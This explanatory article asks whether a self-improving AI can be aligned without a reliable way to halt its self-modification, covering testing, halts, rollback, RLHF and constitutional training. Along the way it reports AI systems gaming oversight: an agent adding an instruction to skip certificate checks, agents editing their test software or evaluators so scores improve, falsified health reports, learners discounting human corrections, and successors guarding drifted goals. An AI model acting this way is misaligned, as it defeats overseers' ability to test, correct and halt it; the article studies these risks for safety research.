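# Whether a self-improving AI system can be aligned without a reliable way to halt its self-modification

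## What are self-modification, prosaic alignment and a halt?

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-modification means a system changing what determines its own later behaviour. The change can be as small as a new line in the instructions the system reads before each task, or it can alter the weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training and determine how the network responds. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Most alignment methods assume a *fixed model*, one whose weights and surrounding software stay the same while people test or use it. A self-modifying system breaks that assumption, which raises the question of whether anyone could align it without a reliable way to halt the changes.

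Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. A *successor* is the improved version, whether it is the old system with better equipment or a new model that the old one helped to build. A *round* is one cycle of proposing a change, making it and putting it to use.

Writers define recursive self-improvement differently, which accounts for some of the confusion in the news. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), allows for human approval but requires that the system also revise the procedure by which it revises itself. The survey represents a learning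 system as *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*). The learner *A* uses experience *E* to arrive at a policy *h*, a way of acting, and *B* stands for the preferences that guide its choice among all the policies that fit the experience. In ordinary machine learning, people usually set *B* in advance. A self-improving system improves *B* on its own using an update function *U*, and the process becomes recursive once the system also revises *U*.

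### What a system can change

An AI agent in 2026 is a language model inside ordinary software, and it can change itself at several layers. The outermost is the prompt, the standing text the model reads before it starts work. In a system called Hyperagents, a "meta-agent" improves a second agent that does the tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. In response, the meta-agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check.

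Memory is whatever the system stores from one task to the next. A coding agent, for example, might save the steps it used to fix each bug so that it can reuse them. Tools are programs the model can call. An agent changes this layer when it writes a script for searching log files and keeps using it. The code layer is the software that runs the model, feeds it information and limits what its output can affect. The system in Hyperagents can modify this layer too, because its meta-agent can edit its own improvement procedure.

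A deeper form of self-modification changes the model's weights. A model does this if it writes practice examples for itself and starts a training run on them. Changing the training process, meaning the code, data and scoring that produce a model, goes deeper still. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and cautions against reading it as a gain in real training runs.

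The last kind of self-modification is building a successor, where the system helps develop a new model. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agents control part of the computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The laboratory has not disclosed how much of the budget they control.

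Changes to prompts, memories, tools and code are the easiest to undo, because a developer who kept the old files can restore them in minutes. A saved copy of the weights also restores an earlier model exactly. But developers cannot easily remove one bad habit from the weights and leave the rest alone, because training spreads its effects over a great many numbers. A developer can revert the code of the training process, but this does not change the models it has already produced. A successor is harder still to undo once it is in use, since it may have written software or trained further models that will outlast it.

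A change is also easy to undo only if somebody knows what to undo. In the certificate experiment, the successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks that had not been used in their development. Further rounds on a clean set of tasks did not stop this. A person could have deleted the line in a second, but would have needed a reason to look for it.

### Prosaic alignment

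The term "prosaic alignment" comes from a 2016 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Prosaic AI alignment*. He asked readers to suppose that developers build artificial general intelligence, a system that can replicate human behaviour, by extending known learning methods, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and argued that alignment research should concentrate on it.

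Christiano worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Developers could compute a score for profit but had no way to compute one for what people actually want. He imagined an autonomous company run by a powerful system trained this way. It might make cheaper widgets, but also sway governments, extort rivals and manipulate the public. Its shareholders could perhaps capture the value it created, but only while they kept effective control of its hardware or its reward signal.

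In 2016, none of the known approaches to the problem was ready to implement, and Christiano described them as research projects with no predictable end date. He thought work could start anyway, because the existing proposals depended very little on technical details that were still unknown. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that the undertaking was probably infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, since the claim has to cover every solution anyone might find. If the problem was insoluble, he wanted people to learn so early, because preventing a catastrophe would then depend on coordination between developers.

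His supposition has held up well. Today's most capable models all use the Transformer, a neural-network design that appeared in 2017. Anthropic describes most progress since then as incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. So prosaic alignment now means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods by training, testing and correcting it, without a new theory of intelligence.

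In practice, developers train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Next they test it for a wide range of problems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and cheating on assigned tasks. It also covers models that deliberately underperform when they notice a test, and testing by outside organisations. If developers find a fault, they adjust the training or add a safeguard, and test again. After release, they monitor how people use the model.

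Every result in this cycle applies to a particular set of weights running in particular software. Developers replace their models often, but they choose when to do so and can leave the new version unchanged until they finish testing it.

### Halt, shutdown, rollback and development pause

A *halt* stops further self-modification but lets the system keep running in its current form. People debating AI often confuse it with three other measures.

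| Measure | Does the system keep running? | Do further changes stop? | Does an earlier version return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Yes, as it is now | Yes | No |
| Shutdown | No | Only those the system was making while it ran | No |
| Rollback | Yes, as the earlier version | Not unless a halt accompanies it | Yes |
| Development pause | Existing systems do | Work on more capable systems stops or slows; existing ones may still change | No |

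If an agent has launched a training run for its successor on other machines, shutting the agent down leaves that run going, whereas a halt would have to stop it too. A rollback without a halt may achieve little, because the restored version can propose the same change again when given the same evidence. A halt disrupts less than a shutdown, since people who depend on the system keep their service, so an operator may order one on weaker grounds. But a halt does not repair a system that has already gone wrong, so someone still has to correct it or roll it back.

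A development pause is a different kind of measure from a halt because it binds companies and governments. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause are that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. Engineering a halt involves no equivalent conditions. A company could fully comply with a pause while its existing agents continued to rewrite their own memories.

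No standard text defines a *reliable* halt, but the purpose of halting implies four conditions.

A halt must stop the system's self-modification the first time an authorised person orders it, because there may be no second attempt. Whether that person will be willing to give the order under commercial pressure is a separate question.

For a halt to work, people must be able to notice a problem, decide on a halt and carry it out before the change does damage that they cannot reverse. A committee can manage this when a round of self-modification takes three months, but a weekly review is too slow when a round takes an hour.

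The halt must also reach every layer. Freezing the weights does little if the system still edits its memory and tools, or if a successor is being trained elsewhere. The layer that holds the controls needs particular care. Pu and colleagues point out that if the improvement mechanism can modify the procedures for auditing and rollback, later revisions may weaken oversight.

Finally, a reliable halt works whatever the system prefers. A preference here means a disposition left by training, such as to keep changing or to finish a task that a halt would interrupt, and need not involve feelings. Corrigibility, a disposition to let developers correct, halt or shut down the system and to help them do so, would make halting easier. But people most need a halt when the system does not cooperate, so a reliable halt cannot depend on corrigibility.

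### How far self-improvement has gone by late 2026

AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of building their successors, but people still take part, and no leading laboratory has reported a system that builds its successor alone.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median guess was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company suspects that even this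 is somewhat high.

Humans still choose what to work on. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

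Anthropic also tested research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would do next from the same starting point. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models are useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but are far from able to replace a researcher who is working well.

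People also review the code that the models write. This review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before the company merges it.

Google described its own position more cautiously in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans were still involved.

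Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The accounts differ partly because he used the term far more loosely than Anthropic, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. He also stressed that humans would keep oversight of the process, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The accounts also differ in substance, since the October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration, while Kavukcuoglu partly credited self-improvement for a faster launch schedule.

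METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the numbers behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The multiple falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check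 much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

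Forecasters read such figures very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, answers "No", based on early evidence from a test named InnovationEval. The two positions are compatible because speed and autonomy are separate quantities. A laboratory can double its pace while people still choose every direction. But a faster pace leaves those people less time in each round to notice that something has gone wrong.

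## Why might alignment depend on being able to halt self-modification?

Developers come to trust a model by testing it and correcting what they find. If the system then rewrites itself, their evidence describes a version that no longer exists. No single text sets out the resulting case for a halt in full, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction from claims that different writers make separately:

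1. Prosaic alignment draws its confidence from testing a particular system and correcting what the tests reveal.
2. Evidence about one version supports claims about a later version only if the changes between them preserve the tested property.
3. Prosaic methods do not guarantee that the changes preserve it.
4. Testing and correction take time.

Developers who rely on prosaic alignment need periods in which the system does not change, and they must be able to stop it from changing when the results are bad.

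Scheduled quiet periods would meet only part of that need. If a system accepts changes only on the first of each month, testers have about four weeks to work. But if a test fails, engineers may not finish the repair before the next changes are due. Someone would then have to halt self-modification by holding those changes back.

### The support for each premise

Google DeepMind's plan for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies heavily on testing (premise 1). It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Developers can then test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions as they surface. At each stage, they need to plan only for the capabilities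 that could plausibly arise over the next few steps of scaling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places similar importance on correction, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will restrain it, by choice or under obligation, at signs of trouble.

Premise 2 is nearly a logical truth, but it covers more than changes to the weights. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) represents an agent at step *t* as *A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ), which stand for its model, memory, tools and workflow. A change to any of these produces a new state, *A*ₜ₊₁. The survey treats safety as a property of the transition between states, which developers must check when they accept the change and again when the agent reuses what it stored. A new memory can therefore make old test results doubtful even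 if the weights have not changed.

The same difficulty arises when a developer has to show that it tested the model it is using. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a hash with an auditor for each checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Comparing hashes shows whether the tested and deployed models are the same, but not how much they differ. One variant of the proposal would accept tests on a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the deployed one, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

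Most of the dispute is about premise 3. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether safety properties that hold after each update still hold when updates combine. For example, a stored shortcut might be harmless until a later update widens the agent's permissions. Pu and colleagues add that constraints verified for one version of an improvement mechanism may fail once the system revises that mechanism.

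*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) also reports that safety eroded along every path of self-modification it examined. SEAgent, an agent that works through a computer screen, completed 39.5% of the unsafe tasks in one test before it evolved and 55.3% afterwards. A few such cases are enough to show that self-modification is not guaranteed to preserve safety, but they do not show how often an ordinary change does harm. Shah and colleagues offer no guarantee either, because they leave goal drift to future work.

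annawang imagines a minimum testing period (premise 4) of 10 days per checkpoint, which might have to grow to 90 because more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI's growing role in building AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that developers should slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. Pacing, as he defines it, lets model training and technical progress continue, and in the later essay he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

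Approximate continuity does not guarantee enough time for human testing. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term for progress that is smooth relative to its inputs, such as research effort, rather than calendar time. If automated researchers put ten years' worth of effort into one year, progress could be smooth for each unit of effort and still leave human testers a tenth of the time. Shah and colleagues expect this problem and propose having AI systems take on more of the safety work.

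### How a test goes stale

Suppose, for illustration, that a test takes 14 days, the system has the desired property when the test begins, and each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of breaking that property. After *n* modifications, the probability that the property still holds is 0.99ⁿ.

| Time between changes | Changes during the test | Probability that the property still holds |
|---|---|---|
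| Two days | 7 | 0.93 |
| One day | 14 | 0.87 |
| Six hours | 56 | 0.57 |
| One hour | 336 | 0.03 |

A good result is slightly out of date but still useful if the system changes every two days, but it is almost worthless by the time it arrives if the system changes hourly. To get back to 0.93 at the hourly rate, developers would have to cut the risk of each change from 1% to about 0.02%, or one in 4,800. In general, if a system changes 48 times as often, each change can carry only about 1/48 of the risk.

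The test length is realistic, since Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of the same length before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The assumption that risks are independent and equal is less realistic. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that keep what they learn, found that failures tended to concentrate in a few of the paths along which agents evolved. If a few systems carry most of the risk, more of the others will remain intact than the formula predicts.

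The way a system chooses its changes can increase the risk of harm. Gong and colleagues give the example of two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. Picking between them at random gives an average of 20%, but a rule that always favours the riskier one, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, raises the figure to 30%. Developers who estimate risk from the pool of proposals would then underestimate the risk of the updates the system adopts.

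A more basic objection is that developers don't have to test the live system. They can save a copy and test that while the original keeps changing. But after 14 days, they have a reliable result for a version that may be 336 changes old. They can solve this by using only tested copies, as annawang proposes. Training continues while each checkpoint waits, and the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. In the post, annawang also considers blocking the next round of training, but rejects the idea because developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints and improvements in method would pile up during the delay.

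So the argument requires the version that people rely on to stay fixed, but development can continue on other versions during a test. This is easy to arrange for weights that developers train separately from everyday use. It is harder for an agent that rewrites its memory as it works, because the copy in use starts to differ from the tested copy on the first day unless someone also freezes the memory.

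### The College Kid Problem

A system that stops modifying itself for every test may still behave badly later, if greater capability puts it in situations the testers could not reproduce. Peter S. Park named this the College Kid Problem in *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers.

The name comes from Lyle and Erik Menendez, brothers who shot their parents dead. Their father, José, had worked hard to turn them into successful businessmen like himself. Park turns the case into a thought experiment about a father, Senior, and a son, Junior. Senior has a tool that reads Junior's mind perfectly, and it shows that Junior wants only to succeed in business as his father did and has a strong aversion to murder. Father and son agree that Junior should increase his capabilities by going to Princeton. Princeton suspends him for plagiarism,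 his life spirals out of control, and he eventually kills Senior for his money.

Before Junior leaves, Senior reasons that because the chance of disaster at home is negligible, it should also be negligible at Princeton. Park thinks this inference is mistaken. Even if Senior could calculate how Junior would behave in any environment described to him, he could not do so for Princeton, because neither of them knows what Princeton contains. Choosing well under uncertainty requires a probability for each possible outcome, and they cannot even list the outcomes. Junior will find out only by going, when it may be too late to prevent a disaster.

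In the AI version, researchers have aligned a human-level AGI in every environment that they and it can reach. To help them, it improves itself and learns to break encryption. It can now enter parts of the internet that none of them have examined, and something there may change how it behaves. The researchers can't rule this out beforehand, because they would need the ability to break encryption to inspect the material, and they don't yet know whether the system is safe with that ability. Even if the system passed every test honestly, the tests only showed that it behaved well in environments the testers could reach, and it could still behave badly elsewhere.

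The real case is weak support for this. By Park's own account, José coached his sons during tennis matches, against the rules, and taught Lyle that rules did not always apply. The fault may therefore have been present at home, where a better observer could have found it. The argument depends mainly on the thought experiment, which shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is. Park is uncertain how likely it is that some unexamined environment would misalign a self-improving system, but is more confident that the lack of access is a fundamental problem. One contributor to *Sharp left turn discourse*, a debate about whether alignment would fail to keep up with a sudden leap in capability, argues that neither optimists nor pessimists can settle arguments about such large shifts by observing today's models.

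Shah and colleagues give some reason to expect smaller surprises. They searched for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step of scaling, and found only a few. If capabilities grow gradually, each step should let a system do only a little more than it could before. But a small gain in ability can sometimes make many new actions possible, as when an agent first obtains a working password. Small steps also protect people only if someone pauses between them to check what has changed.

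Park's remedies include isolating the research machines from outside networks and proving results that hold across a wide class of environments. Researchers could also send specialised tools, which do not act on their own, to explore the new territory before the AGI does. Given enough time, they might learn whether the AGI would misbehave there. This remedy depends on being able to make the AGI postpone its improvement until the researchers finish. Park expects AI companies to find the wait financially unappealing and to press for exploring tools so powerful that they become dangerous themselves.

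### Falling back to a safe mode

A commenter on Park's post replies that engineers already have a way to deal with unfamiliar conditions. An AI system can predict what it will observe next. If its predictions stay wrong for many observations in a row, it has left the conditions it understands, and a simpler backup should take over. Aircraft and hybrid cars have a "limp mode" of this kind. A Waymo driverless car might use backup power, a single camera and a separate braking and steering controller to come to a reasonably safe stop. The backup takes control by cutting the main system's power or ignoring its commands.

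For an AGI, the commenter would run several models side by side and give control to whichever predicts best in the current situation. Automated processes could keep upgrading the models, but not the software that compares them and selects which one has control.

This design would help when a system is confused. A robot in a smoke-filled room makes bad predictions, and control could switch within a second, much faster than a committee could decide. The College Kid Problem is different because Junior could understand Princeton well and still become dangerous there. Prediction error measures how well a system anticipates events, and a more capable system usually anticipates them better. An AI that breaks into an encrypted network and finds what it expected would not set off an alarm. Giving control to the best predictor might even favour the most capable model over the best behaved one.

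The alarm has another weakness if it relies on health reports from the main system, since a misaligned system could falsify them. It is also unclear what the safe mode would be. A car can usually pull over, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database has no similarly safe place to stop. Most importantly, the commenter's limp mode design works only if the switching software never modifies itself, so it still requires a permanent halt on self-modification in one layer.

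### Necessary in logic, in practice, or as insurance

A self-modifying system could be aligned even if nobody could halt it, because it might keep good goals through a thousand changes by luck. Nobody would have good grounds for thinking it was aligned, however. The claim that alignment depends on a halt is therefore false if it means that a halt is logically necessary, but people can also mean other things by it.

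The weaker claim that nobody could *know* such a system to be aligned also fails if a proof could cover all of its future changes. Pu and colleagues cite formal studies of self-modification that reach results under assumptions about how a system preserves its goals and reasons about its successors. Real systems may not satisfy those assumptions, but even a hypothetical exception is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity. A narrower version could still be true. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve safety when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. If it cannot, complete autonomy and safety conflict by definition.

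The four premises support the more modest, practical claim that, with current prosaic methods, developers cannot have well-founded confidence in a system that keeps changing unless they can halt the changes. New research could overturn this claim. Gong and colleagues ask which safety properties could be invariants, meaning properties that stay true through every change in a long and varied sequence. If researchers found a way to make honesty an invariant, for example, developers would no longer need to be able to halt a system's changes to keep it honest.

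The weakest claim is that a way to halt self-modification is a worthwhile precaution. Someone who expects other methods to work may still want one if its drawbacks are small compared with the losses it could prevent. Anthropic similarly says that the world would benefit from having the option to pause AI development.

The closest estimate of how much a halt would delay AI progress comes from waiting periods, a milder measure. Anthropic bars each new frontier model from research on improving later models for the first 14 days after training, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the effect of such waits on how AI progress might accelerate. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were this short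 because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

Waiting 14 days per generation of Claude is a small sacrifice, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it offers equally little protection. If people lose control of AI after six more generations, he calculates, the waits postpone the disaster by only 84 days, even if all progress stops during each one. A halt offers better protection because it can last until the repair is finished, but this also means nobody can say beforehand how much delay it will cause.

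### Why a halt is not sufficient

Even if alignment requires a reliable way to halt self-modification, having one would not guarantee alignment. If developers built a halt that stopped every change immediately, they would still have no reason to use it when their tests missed a fault. If the tests caught 60% of serious faults, the halt would give people a chance to deal with only that 60%. In practice, nobody can calculate this share because, as Gong and colleagues point out, undiscovered failures cannot be counted.

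*Beyond Endpoint Performance* suggests that bad updates can be hard to detect. The study compared the check made when an agent was choosing an update with the agent's later performance on unseen episodes, and the two agreed only about 56% of the time. Accepting updates more cautiously reduced visible setbacks but did not make the evaluations more accurate. The experiments measured task performance, and misaligned goals are probably harder to measure.

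A self-modifying system can also change in ways that defeat a particular test. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that learns to alter the software that runs its tests. A test designed to catch the agent bypassing a permission check would not detect this. If the system revises its own evaluator, its safety score may improve merely because the new evaluator is more lenient. Developers can check for this by scoring the same saved version of the system with both evaluators. A halt gives them time to make that comparison, but they must first suspect that the score is misleading.

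Anthropic says that today's rare cases of misalignment might compound as models build their successors, and that it may be impossible to build and verify tools that would detect this.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that an AI could foresee a drift in its values, and so stop improving itself just beforehand, unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal workings. Once its values had drifted, it would be too late to rely on the system's cooperation, because a successor with new goals would act to keep them.

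Even if people halt self-modification in time, they still have to repair the faulty system. Gong and colleagues distinguish a failure that developers have fixed from one that has merely stopped showing up in current tests. If developers mistake an unfixed failure for a fixed one and lift the halt, the system may carry the fault into every later round of self-modification.

### Which premise each escape denies

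Anyone who thinks prosaic alignment can do without a halt has to reject one of the premises or show that it does not apply, and there is no obvious way to do this for premise 2. Premise 3 would not matter if a self-modifying system preserved its own goals, because the system would then provide the guarantee that the developers' methods lack. External safety gates could also provide that guarantee by checking each change before it takes effect, although a slow gate would pause the system during each check. Feedback control is a response to premise 4 rather than premise 3. Testing and correction may take time, but the system need not stop if they keep pace with its changes. A developer who could prove a system aligned from its design could reject premise 1, but would no longer be doing prosaic alignment.

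The argument also depends on the assumption that a system will go on changing unless someone stops it. But Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, for many of the same reasons people do. He allows that some systems might be able to improve themselves without being able to recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve safely.

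People would most need a way to halt the systems that fail to recognise the danger of modifying themselves. Agents in 2026 already rewrite their instructions, memories and code when developers set them up to do so, and they show no sign of the reluctance that Salib predicts for more capable systems. Even a system that did hold back would do so because of its own preferences, which a later change could alter.

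## Which alignment methods still work when the model changes?

Even if alignment does not survive a change to the model, developers may be able to restore it by applying their methods again. How practical this is depends on the method. Some methods produce something reusable, such as human ratings or a list of written principles. Others produce findings, such as a test result or a map of a model's internal workings, that describe one set of weights and go out of date when those weights change.

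### Training on human or AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people.

Alignment training with a reward model keeps its effect if the system's weights stay fixed afterwards. In a self-modifying system, later training for other purposes changes the same weights and can undo that effect. The reward model also goes out of date, because it was trained on an older version's answers and its scores are less reliable for kinds of answers that the raters never saw.

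In a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope and two colleagues described how the damage could build up. Suppose a model with a slight prejudice against some group cleans its successor's training data by deleting texts it judges factually implausible. It deletes a few too many favourable texts about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The successor learns a stronger prejudice, which affects how it cleans the data for the next round.

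The meaning of a model's words can also drift. In one of Pope's examples, reinforcement learning on maths problems made a model's final answers more accurate but added mistakes to its written working. Anyone who rates such a model by its working is rewarding text that no longer explains the answer.

Pope considers changes to training data riskier than changes to a model's architecture or training algorithm, because behaviour comes mostly from the data. A model with a new architecture would probably still respond to RLHF after some tuning. Pope holds this view tentatively and wants experiments to test it.

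The natural extension of RLHF is to repeat it every round, mixing in old examples so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier. Pope cites researchers at Meta who preserved almost all of a model's earlier performance by replaying only 1% of the old data. But they measured performance on tasks, and values are harder to measure than skills. If the system chooses which old examples to keep, its choices can also amplify a bias over time.

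Repeating human feedback each time the model changes takes a lot of human labour. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes human ratings as expensive and hard to scale, and says the raters' own cognitive limits may cap what a model can learn from them. Suppose one round of feedback takes 20,000 comparisons and a rater makes 200 a day. Daily rounds would need 100 raters, and hourly rounds would need 2,400. Self-rewarding models avoid this labour by grading their own answers, but any change that distorts a model's judgement also distorts its grades.

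### Why a fixed amount of correction can lose its force

Repeating the feedback helps only if the changed system still learns from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call a system *teachable* if it can still learn from new corrections after any sequence of changes its controls allow. Their argument builds on a theorem from their earlier paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025).

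The theorem concerns a learner that picks a rule from a family of possible rules after seeing *m* examples. The family is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense if enough examples make it very likely that the chosen rule is nearly as good as the best one available, whatever the source of the data. Formally, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*R*(*ĥ*) ≤ inf *R*(*h*) + *ε*

Here *R* is the error rate on new cases, *ĥ* is the rule the learner picks, and inf *R*(*h*) is the lowest error rate rules in the family can approach. Given enough examples, the margins *ε* and *δ* can be as small as one likes. Whether a family is learnable depends on its capacity, or flexibility. A common measure of capacity is the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way.

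A self-modifying learner can change the family of rules it chooses from, as well as the rule it chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore combine all the families that the learner could reach by following its own policy for accepting changes. They prove that learnability is preserved if and only if the capacity of this combined family has a finite limit. Limiting each family separately is not enough. For example, a million families might each contain a single rule, and so have no flexibility, but a learner that can move among them has a million rules to choose from.

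In their example, a learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can draw up to *d* boundaries, which gives the family a capacity of *d* + 1. The learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has, so each step looks like progress.

Now suppose a person gives this learner 20 corrections. At degree 1 it can draw only one boundary, so if it matches all 20, it has probably put the boundary in about the right place. At degree 19 it can match any 20 corrections, even random ones, so a match is no reason to expect a correct answer to the 21st case, because far too many rules fit the same corrections. Standard bounds on the error grow roughly with √(*K*/*m*), where *K* is the capacity and *m* is the number of corrections, so a system that becomes 100 times more flexible needs about 100 times as many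 corrections for the same assurance.

A correction might change an AI agent's behavior only in situations like the one corrected. For example, an agent corrected for misleading a customer about a refund might become honest about refunds but keep misleading customers about delivery dates.

The theorem leads to an acceptance rule that lets the system adopt a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. A new search procedure can easily satisfy the cap, since it changes how the learner searches its family of candidate rules without changing the family. The acceptance rule offers no protection if the system can edit the cap, so Wang and colleagues want it enforced by something the system can't change.

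Learning may still work well beyond the point where the theorem's guarantee ends. Large neural networks already have too much capacity for such bounds to be useful, yet they generalise well in practice. The proof also assumes that examples arrive independently from an unchanging source. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that self-evolving agents break this kind of assumption, because they produce their own data and evaluators. It recovers guarantees by freezing the base model, which halts self-modification in the largest layer, and letting the agent change only a small adapter and the surrounding software.

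A system can also become hard to correct without growing. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its update rule until the corrections have almost no weight. Meanwhile, training still runs every round and performance on the task keeps improving.

Their experiment on this point is small. They trained one classifier up to a set limit and another to more than twice that limit. Accuracy hardly differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same batch of corrections then improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. The results varied by more than 0.3 points from run to run, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be noise. They also held the family of rules fixed, so the experiment did not test growth in capacity.

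### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Training on these revisions and judgments teaches the model to follow the principles by habit.

The text of a constitution stays the same when the weights change, and developers can use it to train every successor, but the habits it produces depend on how each version interprets it. A successor might handle all the familiar cases well even though its notion of "harm" has narrowed to exclude unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a constitution stabilises a system only while the system keeps treating it as binding and applying it in new situations.

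An extended version of constitutional AI would train each successor on the principles again, then test how it interprets them in new cases written by people. This needs fewer human raters than RLHF because a model does most of the grading. But people have to keep writing new cases, and judging the system's answers gets harder as its work gets harder to follow.

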